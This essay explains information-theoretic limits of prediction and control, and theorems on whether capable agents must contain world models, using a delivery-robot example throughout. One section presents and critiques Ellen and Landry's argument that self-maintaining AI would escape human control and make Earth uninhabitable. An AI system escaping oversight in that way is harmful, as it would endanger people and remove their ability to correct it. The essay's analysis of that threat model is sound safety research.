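Even when the true model is missing, designers can rule out infinite surprisal because digital sensors have a finite number of possible readings. If a sensor has 100 possible readings, the robot can put 99% of its belief on its model's forecast and spread the other 1% evenly over all of them. Each reading then has a probability of at least 0.01/100 = 0.0001, so its surprisal can't exceed log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. This applies Hutter's argument about prior weights to a single reading and a candidate model in which every reading is equally likely. If the original forecasts were right, the precaution adds at most 0.0145 bits of surprisal per reading.

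The limit holds whatever caused the reading, whether ice, a burst pipe or something nobody has imagined. But it applies to each reading separately, so a thousand readings could carry up to 13,300 bits. It is also higher for sensors that record more detail. A camera image of a million pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has a limit of about 24 million bits.

No similar argument limits the loss. The list of possible readings is complete, but it doesn't include the situations that could produce them. If the reading is "wheels no longer turning", the cause may be a pebble that delays the robot by ten seconds, ice that delays it by 40 minutes, or wet cement that ruins it. The surprisal is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the reading and the belief. For any given loss, there could be a situation that produces the same readings and a larger loss, and ruling it out requires some knowledge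 of the courtyard.

The spare 1% lets the robot keep calculating after an unexpected reading, and a program can use unusually high surprisal as an alarm. But like a catch-all outcome, the spare 1% doesn't help the robot choose an action.

### Free energy and the dark room

Calculating surprisal exactly can be difficult, because the agent has to add up the probability of the observation over every hidden state that might have produced it. *Active inference*, a framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses a substitute called *variational free energy*. Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, give the formula. Let *o* be the observation, *s* the hidden state, *p* the agent's model and *q*(*s*) its working belief about the state. Then

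*F* = *D*(*q*(*s*) ‖ *p*(*s*|*o*)) − log *p*(*o*)

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the working belief and the exact Bayesian one. Since *D* is never negative, *F* is never smaller than the surprisal, −log *p*(*o*). An agent that lowers *F* by improving *q* brings its belief closer to the exact answer, and the two quantities are equal when it gets there.

Suppose a robot gives ice a probability of 0.05 and has a slip sensor that triggers with probability 0.9 on ice and 0.1 on dry ground. The sensor triggers, which had a probability of 0.14, so the surprisal is 2.84 bits. If the robot keeps its old belief, its free energy is 3.16 bits. If it updates correctly, raising the probability of ice to 0.32, the free energy falls to its minimum, 2.84 bits. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* splits this minimum into two parts. One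 is Bayesian surprise, here 0.53 bits. The other is the surprisal the reading would have if the robot knew whether the ground was icy, averaged over its updated belief, here 2.30 bits. This second part is large because the ground is probably dry, and the sensor seldom triggers on dry ground.

Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal under the agent's own model. It doesn't limit how far that model diverges from the world, so low free energy is no evidence that the model includes everything relevant.

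An agent can also reduce surprisal by choosing what to observe. Critics of active inference therefore object that an agent which only minimises surprisal should find a dark, silent room and stay there. The delivery robot, for example, could park in a cupboard, where every reading is predictable, instead of making deliveries.

The usual reply is that the agent's objective includes more than predictability. In the version that Hodson and colleagues use, the agent selects actions with low *expected free energy*. This measure favours actions that should reduce uncertainty about hidden states, which staying in a cupboard does not do. It also favours actions that should lead to observations the agent prefers. These preferences take the form of a fixed probability distribution in which better observations are more "probable". If a completed delivery has a probability of 0.99 in this distribution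 and a missed one has 0.01, every day in the cupboard adds 6.6 bits to the expected free energy.

This answers the objection, but by changing the meaning of "surprise". Hodson and colleagues state explicitly that the preferred distribution differs from the observations the agent expects. A robot in a cupboard can forecast with certainty that it will miss today's delivery and still score badly, so the score measures how disappointing the result is and has little to do with whether the robot predicted it. The critics are right about an agent that minimises surprisal in the ordinary sense, because such an agent would do better to unplug the thermometer.

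Agents with the fuller objective do explore. Hodson and colleagues tested several in a simulated search for food and other resources on a 10 × 10 grid, where the resources moved with the seasons. In early trials, an agent that also planned how to improve its model survived 8.2% longer on average than one that planned only to reduce its uncertainty about hidden states.

### Chaos

A correct model does not guarantee good predictions. In a *chaotic* system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that this makes some predictions impossible even for an agent with unlimited computing power, as long as it obeys the laws of physics. The agent's measurements have finite precision and its model leaves out weak outside forces, and the resulting errors grow until the forecast is useless. Heninger and Johnson note that weather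 simulations do worse than historical averages after about 10 days.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out a simple case in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the others. Consider two parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at points where its surface faces slightly different directions, and they leave at an angle to each other of at least 2*d*/*R*. By the next disk they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* = 5*d* apart, so the uncertainty in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, becomes 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from predicting many more bounces, because fixing the ball's position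 more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

Better measurement helps, but slowly. An agent that knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it after 4 bounces, and a millionfold improvement, to the width of an atom, gains only 8 more. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) reports a similar result for a one-line equation that generates chaotic motion, where a millionfold improvement in the starting measurement extended the useful forecast from 49 seconds to 74. The paper also cites research finding that local weather can't be forecast more than 15 to 16 days ahead, however good the data.

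Heninger and Johnson accept that an agent can often predict the statistics of simple chaotic motion, such as how often the ball hits each disk. The agent can then still have correct probabilities, and the surprise that remains is entropy. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

### Steering instead of predicting

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at planning. One reply is that an agent can often succeed without predicting the chaotic part. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, pointed out that people cope with weather largely by preparing for whatever comes. Heninger's essay *You can't predict a game of pinball* gives another example. Professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that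 return it to them, so it spends little time among the disks. Heninger treats this as evidence of a limit on skill, but a reply to the essay says that control usually means avoiding chaotic situations.

Other commenters went further, claiming that chaos helps an agent steer because a tiny push can have a large effect later. This requires the agent to know the system's state and how it will respond, so the same limits on measurement apply. One of them also noted that the agent has to keep intervening, since a chaotic system drifts away once contact is lost. The amount of sensing this takes depends on the control method, and some methods need very little. For example, rapidly shaking the pivot of a double pendulum, a standard example of chaos, can hold it upright without any forecast of its swings.

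The reply is right that unpredictability somewhere in the world doesn't by itself limit what an agent can achieve, but the argument depends on there being a predictable alternative with acceptable drawbacks. Heninger mentions that some pinball ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and guesses that the designers wanted to restore the chaos. In the courtyard example, the predictable indoor route takes 2 minutes longer on average than crossing without a check.

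The agent must also know which region is unpredictable. A pinball player can see the disks, but a robot without ice in its model treats the courtyard as perfectly predictable. If the robot prefers predictable routes and its model includes occasional crowding in the corridors, it will choose the icy courtyard.

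## How much control limited sensing allows

An agent that cannot predict its surroundings can often still control them if it keeps measuring and correcting. Information theorists and control engineers have worked out how much measuring this takes, in bits.

### Mutual information

*Mutual information* is the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. If *X* is the state of the environment and *C* is the action a controller takes, then

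*I*(*X*;*C*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*C*)

where *H*(*X*) is the entropy of the state and *H*(*X*|*C*) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows the action. It is zero if the two are independent and can't exceed *H*(*X*).

If the courtyard is icy on 5% of days, the entropy of whether it is icy on a given day is 0.286 bits, and a perfect check removes all of that uncertainty. The slip sensor described earlier removes only 0.115 bits on average, which is also the average Bayesian surprise of its readings.

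Information improves control only if it affects the agent's actions. A robot whose model leaves out ice takes the same route every day, however good its camera is, so the mutual information between the ice and its route is zero.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Suppose a door has a single button, which opens the door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The door starts open on half of all mornings, and the robot wants it open. If the robot always presses the button, never presses it, or tosses a coin to decide, the door ends up open half the time, so its entropy stays at 1 bit. A robot that can see the door presses the button only when the door is shut, and the entropy falls to zero.

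A camera that is right 90% of the time gives the robot 0.531 bits of information about the door. If the robot trusts the camera, the door ends up open on 90% of mornings. The entropy of the door's state therefore falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, a reduction equal to the information the camera supplied.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, use an abstract version of this example, a bit that the controller can either keep or flip. Their theorem applies to any system:

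Δ*H* ≤ Δ*H*_blind + *I*(*X*;*C*)

Δ*H* is the entropy of the state before the action minus its entropy afterwards. Δ*H*_blind is the largest reduction a controller can achieve from any starting distribution without information about the state. Δ*H*_blind is zero in the door example.

The proof groups the possible situations by the action that the controller takes in them. Within each group the action is fixed, so the controller can lower the group's entropy by at most Δ*H*_blind, the limit for a blind controller. Before the action, the average entropy within the groups is *H*(*X*|*C*), which is lower than *H*(*X*) by the mutual information. Recombining the groups after the action cannot lower the entropy, so the total reduction is at most Δ*H*_blind plus the mutual information. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, describe a controller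 with sensors as a collection of blind controllers, each working on a narrower range of states.

The theorem holds whatever the agent believes, because it uses the true probabilities. Touchette and Lloyd note that these can cover noise, an unknown environment and unmodelled dynamics. An agent with a poor model therefore faces the same limit, and will often achieve much less control than the limit allows.

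Low entropy also doesn't guarantee the intended outcome, only a predictable one. A robot that misunderstands the button and presses it whenever the door is open will leave the door shut every morning. It reduces the entropy by a full bit but achieves the opposite of its goal. Touchette and Lloyd argue that limiting entropy is necessary for control, but they accept that it is not sufficient.

### When the bound says nothing

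The bound becomes useless if blind control is already good at reducing entropy. Suppose the door has a second button that shuts it whatever its position. A blind robot can press this button every morning and reduce the entropy from 1 bit to zero, so Δ*H*_blind is now 1 bit, the most entropy the door can have. The theorem then no longer implies that the robot needs any information. Yet a robot that must get the door open with at most one press still has to know whether it is shut.

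*Proof Explained*, a forum guide to the theorem, works through a less extreme case. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string. If they match, the output is 00000; otherwise the output is the computer's string. A player who sees the first four digits and guesses that the last is 1 reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. The largest reduction possible without seeing any digits is 1 bit, so the theorem implies that the player had at least 5 − 2.83 − 1 = 1.17 bits of information, which is consistent with the 4 bits the player had.

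The bound improves in a harsher version of the game, in which a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000. A blind player can't reduce the entropy at all in this version. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same sighted player is right every time and reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, so the theorem correctly implies at least 4 bits of information.

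The harsher game also shows why Δ*H*_blind has to cover every starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, even the best blind strategy raises the entropy from 4 bits to 4.95, while the sighted player reduces it to zero. Four bits of information therefore give the sighted player a 4.95-bit advantage over a blind player with the same starting distribution. People sometimes summarise the theorem as saying that one bit of sensing gives at most one bit of control, but this is true only when the sighted player is compared with the best blind result from any starting distribution.

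### Steering towards a goal

A version of the theorem posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 measures success by closeness to a goal instead of by entropy. Its author, a research fellow at Dovetail Research, acknowledged significant help with the proofs from two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes. A policy's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the goal and the outcomes the policy produces, averaged over the situations it may face. The theorem's lower limit on the mutual information between the policy's actions and the environment is the best blind policy's loss minus this policy's loss, minus a correction. If a policy achieves the goal exactly, the limit equals the best blind policy's loss.

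One of the post's examples is an agent that can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain. The best policy without information about the weather is to toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, which succeeds half the time in either weather and has a loss of 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The original theorem implies nothing here, because an agent without any information can reduce the entropy to zero by staying at home every day, which makes failure certain.

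Another example is a service with six possible faults and five repair actions, where each fault can be fixed by at least one action. An agent that always chooses a correct repair must have at least as many bits of information as the best blind policy loses. Calculating that loss requires only the frequency of each fault and a list of which actions fix it, and the post gives a step-by-step method for approximating it. Suppose the faults are equally likely, one action fixes two of them, and each of the other four actions fixes one. The best blind policy chooses the double repair a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time. Its loss is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits for the two faults that share a repair and log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits for the other four, an average of 2.25 bits.

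If a blind policy picks a correct repair with probability *p*, narrowing its choice to the correct repairs takes at least log₂(1/*p*) bits. Readers can check this and similar results for perfect policies without the longer proofs. The general theorem, which covers imperfect policies, depends on the post's correction term and deserves more caution until others have verified it.

By the same reasoning, a robot that always takes the faster route across campus needs an average of only 0.286 bits of information about ice per day, while its camera may deliver millions of bits in every image. The difficulty is in making the relevant information affect the choice of route, and none of these theorems identifies which information is relevant.

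### Requisite variety

In the 1950s, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated a simpler limit that he called the *law of requisite variety*. The law counts possibilities, so it doesn't need probabilities. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, a regulator with *R* responses facing *D* disturbances can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below *D*/*R*.

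For example, suppose someone knocks a dial with 12 positions to an unknown position overnight, and a robot can turn it by 0, 3, 6 or 9 places. If the robot always makes the same turn, the dial can still end up in any of the 12 positions. If it chooses among the four turns based on what it senses, it can reduce these to 12/4 = 3. It can do no better even with a perfect view of the dial, because it has only four turns to choose from.

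The law holds only under Ashby's condition, so it doesn't prove that a controller must always be as complex as whatever it controls, though people sometimes cite it as proof. If the dial has a lever that returns it to zero from any position, the robot can counter all 12 disturbances with that one response, without looking. Like the button that always shuts the door, the lever removes the differences between states, so the robot doesn't need to measure them.

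### The data-rate theorem

When errors grow between corrections, a controller needs enough information at each step to offset the growth. Suppose it is trying to keep a quantity near zero, such as a machine's distance from its intended path, and any uncorrected error grows by a factor *a* at each step. If the controller knows only that the error lies in an interval of width *W*, the interval will be *aW* wide after one step. A measurement of *R* bits can divide that interval into 2^*R* equal parts and show which part contains the error. The controller then corrects for the middle of that part, leaving an interval of width *aW*/2^*R*. This is narrower than *W* only if 2^*R* is greater than *a*, so the controller needs more than log₂ *a* bits per step to shrink the interval.

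Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, established the general version for linear systems in 2004. Such a system can have several independent directions in which errors grow. It is possible to stabilise it only if the sensing rate *R*, in bits per step, satisfies

*R* > Σ log₂ |*aᵢ*|

where the sum covers the growth factors *aᵢ* that are greater than 1 in size. Touchette and Lloyd had found a similar limit for chaotic systems: if uncertainty expands by a factor of at least 2^λ per step whichever correction the controller chooses, each measurement has to supply at least λ bits.

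For a growth factor of 5, as with the pinball, the minimum is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits per step. With 2 bits, the uncertainty is multiplied by 5/4 at each step and is about nine times as large after ten steps. With 3 bits, it shrinks to 5/8 of its size at each step. A controller can also use 2 bits on some steps and 3 on others, provided the average is above 2.32.

Stabilising a system limits the agent's uncertainty but does not eliminate it. Suppose a random push arrives between measurements, and its size can fall anywhere in a range of width *d*. A controller with 3 bits per step can hold the uncertainty at about 2.7*d*, and one with 8 bits can hold it at 1.02*d*. More data cannot bring it below *d*, because the latest push always arrives after the latest measurement.

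The required rates can be very low. For a weight balanced on a light rod 1 metre long, a small lean grows about 23-fold per second, so the controller needs about 4.5 bits per second. If the rod can also fall sideways, there are two unstable directions and the minimum doubles to about 9 bits per second. Air currents, the rod's temperature and everything else in the room add nothing to this minimum, as long as their effect on the rod stays bounded.

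The theorem assumes that the bits arrive in time and without errors, that the controller can make large enough corrections, and that it knows the growth factors and the effects of its corrections. Robust control theory studies how wrong those assumed dynamics can be before feedback can no longer compensate. The bits must also carry information about the growing quantities. If a growing error never affects any sensor reading, no data rate is high enough to control it.

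### The "limits to control" argument

AI safety researcher Remmelt Ellen and his mentor Forrest Landry argue that limits of this kind make it impossible to keep advanced AI safe in the long run. They mean AI that learns continually and maintains and replaces its own hardware without human help. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen gives the field three aims: to verify limits on controlling such AI by any method, to find dangerous processes that exceed those limits, and to prove that long-term safety is therefore impossible. The argument has five premises.

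1. There are limits to how fully any system can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a forum summary of the argument, begins with this premise.
2. Machinery that repairs itself and learns new code keeps changing, so some of its effects on the world will be ones that it did not foresee.
3. Some of these effects help the components that caused them to last longer or multiply. Such components become more common, as in natural selection, whether or not anybody intended it.
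4. Machines and people need different conditions. Melting silicon to make chips, for example, takes more than 1,400 °C. Over time, selection for what machines need will push the environment outside the range in which people can live.
5. Holding back this selection takes more control than any system can have.

The conclusion is that such AI would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if it started with good goals and was far more intelligent than its designers.

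Outcomes can stay within acceptable bounds even when an agent can't track all of its effects. It is hard to dispute that every system has limits. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem and the data-rate theorem are precise examples, and a robot crossing a courtyard can't track every effect it has on the air and the paving. But a person balancing a rod also fails to track nearly everything in the room, and still keeps the rod up using a few bits of information per second. Limited sensing is the obstacle only if the untracked effects grow, and either grow faster than the sensors can follow or stay hidden from them. Even then, a reset may remove the effects without anyone measuring them. For example, an operator who reinstalls a program from a clean copy each night also removes changes that nobody had noticed.

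A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* similarly objected that small errors need not compound. The commenter wrote that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by using backups and safety margins to cancel out errors, and that greater intelligence should make this easier.

Defenders of the argument agreed that engineers can reliably correct errors in individual bits and that redundancy works well in aviation, but pointed out that aircraft software isn't constantly rewriting itself. They said that adding components to make a system more intelligent increases the number of possible interactions much faster than the capacity to monitor them. Above all, they argued that selection preserves whichever errors help components spread, so the errors aren't random and may not cancel out as random ones can.

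This last answer addresses the objection, because selection would make some untracked effects grow, but it doesn't show that they would grow too fast to control. In the linear model, a population of unwanted components that doubles every month adds 1 bit per month to the required data rate. Even a billion independent populations of this kind would add less than 400 bits per second. Counting possible interactions changes this calculation only if the interactions create more growing directions or faster growth, and the defenders don't estimate either in their replies.

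Their stronger point is about relevance. One defender cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, although the company and its regulator had tightened their controls after two earlier crashes. Control fails where nobody thought to look, the defender wrote, and no number of further checks can show that a model includes everything relevant. The data-rate theorem doesn't help with this problem of the unmodelled variable, since a controller can't allocate bits to a quantity that its model omits. The Boeing case, though, supports a narrower conclusion than the one Ellen and Landry draw. The controls failed to prevent the surprise, but the damage stayed limited. The aircraft landed safely, the authorities grounded similar aircraft, and inspectors then knew what to look for.

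The argument therefore depends on its last premise, that the control needed exceeds the control available, and commenters on both sides identified this as the crux. The forum summary does not try to prove it. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply was that conveying the reasoning takes long conversations. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, which describes a project involving both Ellen and Landry, states that nobody has yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proves the claim from empirically sound premises. The project aims to construct one, starting with a toy model that compares the range of effects on which selection can act with the range that a control system can correct. To settle the matter, the theorem would have to show that the uncorrected effects keep growing, not only that there are more effects than a controller can track.

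## Whether a robust agent can leave a relevant variable out of its model

Suppose one courtyard is always dry and another is always icy. Going indoors takes 6 minutes in either case, while crossing takes 2 minutes in the dry courtyard and an average of 42 in the icy one. A robot that knows which courtyard it faces crosses the dry one and goes indoors to avoid the icy one. A second robot behaves identically in both, crossing with probability *c* and otherwise going indoors. Compared with the first robot, it loses an average of 4(1 − *c*) minutes in the dry courtyard and 36*c* minutes in the icy one. For any *c*, at least one of these losses is 3.6 minutes or more. A robot that keeps its regret below 3.6 minutes in both courtyards must therefore behave differently in them, so its behaviour carries information about ice.

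If a variable changes which action is best, and an agent keeps its regret low when that variable shifts, its policy must carry information about the variable. Several theorems make this precise, and some researchers conclude from them that any sufficiently capable agent must have a model of its world. If they are right, designers would have less reason to worry about omissions, because a robust agent could not leave anything relevant out of its model.

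### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved an early version of the idea in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970). In their setup, a system is in some state, a regulator picks a response, and the two together determine an outcome. Regulation succeeds if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

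To prove this, suppose the regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. Moving a little probability from one response to the other can make the distribution of outcomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. If the two responses lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one and lose nothing.

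Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns a response to each state, a model of the system. But the rule may assign the same response to every state. For example, a machine that presses the "always shut" button each morning reduces the entropy of a door's position to zero. By this definition the machine is a model of the door, although nothing it does depends on the door. Conant and Ashby also concede that some optimal regulators are not models even in this sense, and describe those as unnecessarily complex.

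In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth called the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he had seen in mathematics. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the principle's definition of "internal model" also fits systems that do not use one, so the theorem is not evidence that agents need an internal model. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version in which every good regulator has a model, but it defines a model as an interpretation that an observer may adopt, and this interpretation can be trivial.

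### Adapting to announced shifts

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, replaced low entropy with a more demanding test. They describe the environment by a *causal model*, which has an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and specifies the probability of each variable given its direct causes. For example, frost causes ice, and ice causes delay. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Someone may then *shift* any variable, with certainty or with some probability, by fixing its value or changing it according to a rule that ignores the other variables. The agent learns what the shift is but gets no practice under it.

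"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that if an agent decides optimally under every shift the paper considers, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects the result. This holds for almost all tasks that meet the paper's assumptions. If the agent's regret is at most a small amount δ, its decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions for all of these shifts.

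The proof varies the shift until the agent changes its decision. Suppose the robot must either cross the courtyard or go indoors, it cannot see ice, and ice forms naturally on a fraction *q* of days. Crossing takes 2 + 40*q* minutes on average, so going indoors is better once the chance of ice exceeds 10%. An experimenter announces that she will ice the courtyard with probability λ and otherwise leave it alone. The chance of ice is now λ + (1 − λ)*q*. If the robot switches to the indoor route when λ reaches 5.3%, the experimenter can solve 0.053 + 0.947*q* = 0.1 and find that *q* is 5%.

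A robot that considers natural ice impossible would switch only at λ = 10%. Just before that point the true chance of ice is 14.5%, so crossing takes 7.8 minutes on average instead of 6. A robot whose regret always stays below 1.8 minutes therefore can't have this belief. If a robot's regret never exceeds 0.4 minutes, its switching point determines *q* to within about one percentage point.

Causal links matter for a similar reason. Suppose frost also lowers the reading of a thermometer by the door, and the robot goes indoors when the reading is low. If someone chills the thermometer, a low reading no longer indicates ice. If someone waters the courtyard on a frosty night, ice becomes more likely at the same reading. To do well under both shifts, the robot needs to know that frost affects both the thermometer and the ice, and that the thermometer does not cause ice.

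The result covers unobserved variables. The robot in this example never sees the ice, yet its decisions depend on how often ice occurs. Richens and Everitt point out that shifting any unseen cause of the outcome can change the best decision, so an agent robust to such shifts has to model that cause.

The theorem has several conditions. The agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine the result. This excludes most control problems, although Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to them. There must be no single policy that is best for every distribution of the variables. The agent must also cope with shifts in all the variables, including every common cause. The theorem covers only "almost all" cases, which leaves out finely balanced ones, such as a variable that changes how much delays vary but not their average. Richens and Everitt also say that their framework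 does not naturally represent a change in the set of variables, such as the appearance of a new hazard.

### Either-or bets

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent always sees the current one, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. (This last condition excludes a robot that can break beyond repair.) A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving any goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

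The proof uses goals that work as bets. For example, a robot must do one of two things:

- press the left button now, then push a door 20 times and have it open at most *k* times;
- press the right button now, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than *k* times.

The first press commits the robot to one side. If each push succeeds with probability 0.9, an ideal robot presses the right button for every *k* up to 17 and the left button from 18 onwards. Someone who sees only these choices can estimate the door's success rate as 18/20 = 0.9. A rate of 0.88 would lead to the same choices, so 20 pushes are too few to distinguish the two rates, though 100 are enough.

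In general, if *P* is the true probability of a transition and *P̂* is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.9, goals of up to 101 steps and a failure rate δ of 10%, the error is at most 0.045. Raising the failure rate to 50% increases this bound to 0.06. Keeping it at 10% but making the goals a hundred times longer reduces the bound to 0.0045. An agent that often fails at long tasks can therefore still need accurate knowledge of the transitions.

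The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error with 101 steps and a 10% failure rate can be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can meet the requirement and still treat such an event as impossible.

They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no model of this kind. If it tries one door rather than another, its choice shows that the first is at least as likely to open, but not how likely either is to open.

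Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, the recovered model's average error was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents became able to achieve longer goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose at random. The extension requires a failure rate below 50%, because an agent can keep its failure rate from exceeding 50% just by tossing a coin to choose a side in every either-or bet. Such an agent wins half the time, and even the best agent can win at most 100% of the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above 50% although its choices carry no information.

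Cifuentes also found that simpler bets are enough. Suppose an optimal robot's first action is a bet either that a door will open on each of the next *r* pushes or that it will fail to open on the next push. If the success rate is 90%, the chance of 21 successes in a row is 10.9%, the chance of 22 is 9.8%, and the chance of one failure is 10%. The robot therefore bets on 21 successes but not on 22, which implies a success rate between about 89.7% and 90.1%.

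The paper also covers agents that cannot see the current state. The goals still refer to true states, so an agent may achieve one without knowing it, which makes the result weaker than it sounds. In the proof, the agent needs knowledge only to place its bet, and then it moves at random until it has made enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow agents were penalized, and that an agent whose goals refer only to its observations may need to know nothing about the hidden world.

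In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has the agent bet, after some history, on whether a given series of actions will produce a given observation. The agent's regret on each bet is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance. Only its average regret over many bets has to be low, so it can do badly on some of them. Nayebi proves that such an agent seldom chooses the wrong side of a bet that is far from even.

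A robot in front of a closed door may have just reached it or just pushed it without success. The view is the same in both situations, but as in the earlier example, the door opens with probability 0.9 in the first and never in the second. A robot that does not remember the failed push has to bet the same way in both. If the two situations are equally common, its best policy is always to bet that the door will stay shut. Its regret is then 0.89 in the first situation and zero in the second, an average of 0.44. Nayebi's general formula gives the same minimum average regret. Any robot with a lower average must have a memory that distinguishes the two histories, as a belief state would.

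Even perfect betting of this kind does not reveal exact probabilities. If a robot always bets on the door opening, this shows only that it should expect the door to open more than half the time. Nayebi therefore adds a second type of bet, in which the robot chooses between winning if the door opens and holding a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. An optimal robot switches to the ticket when the ticket is more likely to win than the door is to open. If the robot's average regret over many such choices is low, the probabilities can be recovered from them.

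### How much an optimal policy reveals

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask how much an observer could learn about an unfamiliar environment from one optimal policy. Their result concerns information about what actions do, unlike the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which concerns information about the current state. The environment has *n* states and *m* actions, the agent always sees the state, and each state has a fixed reward, with the rewards not all equal. The observer initially treats all possible transition probabilities as equally likely.

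There are *mⁿ* policies that assign one of *m* actions to each of *n* states. Swapping the effects of actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, so each policy is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possible environments by a factor of *mⁿ*, or *n* log₂ *m* bits.

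For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this is 46 bits. The environment has 20 × 5 × 19 = 1,900 independent transition probabilities, so one optimal policy leaves most of them almost unconstrained. A table that lists the action for each state also takes 46 bits, so an agent can have all the information the theorem requires in such a table. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form of an agent's internal model.

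The figure depends on what the observer believes about the environment beforehand. Someone who already knows how the environment works learns nothing about it from the policy. The assumption that all transition probabilities are equally likely also makes the choice of action matter in almost every state, whereas a real robot may have thousands of states in which any reasonable action is good enough.

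### Doing without the variable

These theorems answer the main criticism of the good regulator theorem, which is that even a constant rule can count as one of Conant and Ashby's models. A constant rule would fail the either-or bets, and the probabilities recovered from an agent's choices have to be close to the true ones. An agent can still manage without a variable in its model in several ways.

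An agent that bets only on observations does not need to distinguish two conditions that always lead to the same observations. Ignoring the difference is harmless if the conditions also lead to the same results, as with whether ice formed an hour earlier or later. But if a robot has no sensor for rain damage to its parcel, the damage changes none of its later observations. Nayebi's theorems then do not imply that the robot must keep track of the damage, although it matters a great deal to the recipient.

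Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. For example, a robot that has worked only in summer can have a perfect record without having any information about ice.

An agent may also respond to a variable's effects without representing the variable. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow, which produces more heat when its blood cools, whatever the cause. They consider this an inferior form of regulation because the blood has to cool first. They note that cold sensors in the skin let the cow respond earlier. Engineers use the same principle in integral control, which corrects a persistent error without identifying its source.

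Suppose a robot measures how slippery the courtyard is before choosing a route, and goes indoors if the ground is slippery, whether from ice, oil or wet leaves. Its route carries information about ice, but it has no variable for ice and cannot distinguish ice from oil. This is consistent with Richens and Everitt's theorem because their assumptions exclude tasks in which one policy is best however often conditions such as ice or oil occur. The robot's task is of this kind if slipperiness is all that matters and the robot can measure it before deciding.

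Finally, the information in a policy may not be a model that the agent can consult. The slipperiness rule picks the right route but can't forecast how many deliveries will be late in January. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. In their method, an outside observer poses the bets and calculates the probabilities from the agent's answers. Their conclusion that there is "no model-free path" to general agents is correct only if "model" means information that such an observer could recover.

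### When the sensors give no sign

Suppose the robot's sensors give no sign of ice and nobody tells it when the courtyard freezes. It then has to behave the same way in the dry courtyard and the icy one, and it loses at least 3.6 minutes in one of them. The theorems imply that the robot cannot be robust without information about the ice, but they do not imply that it will acquire that information.

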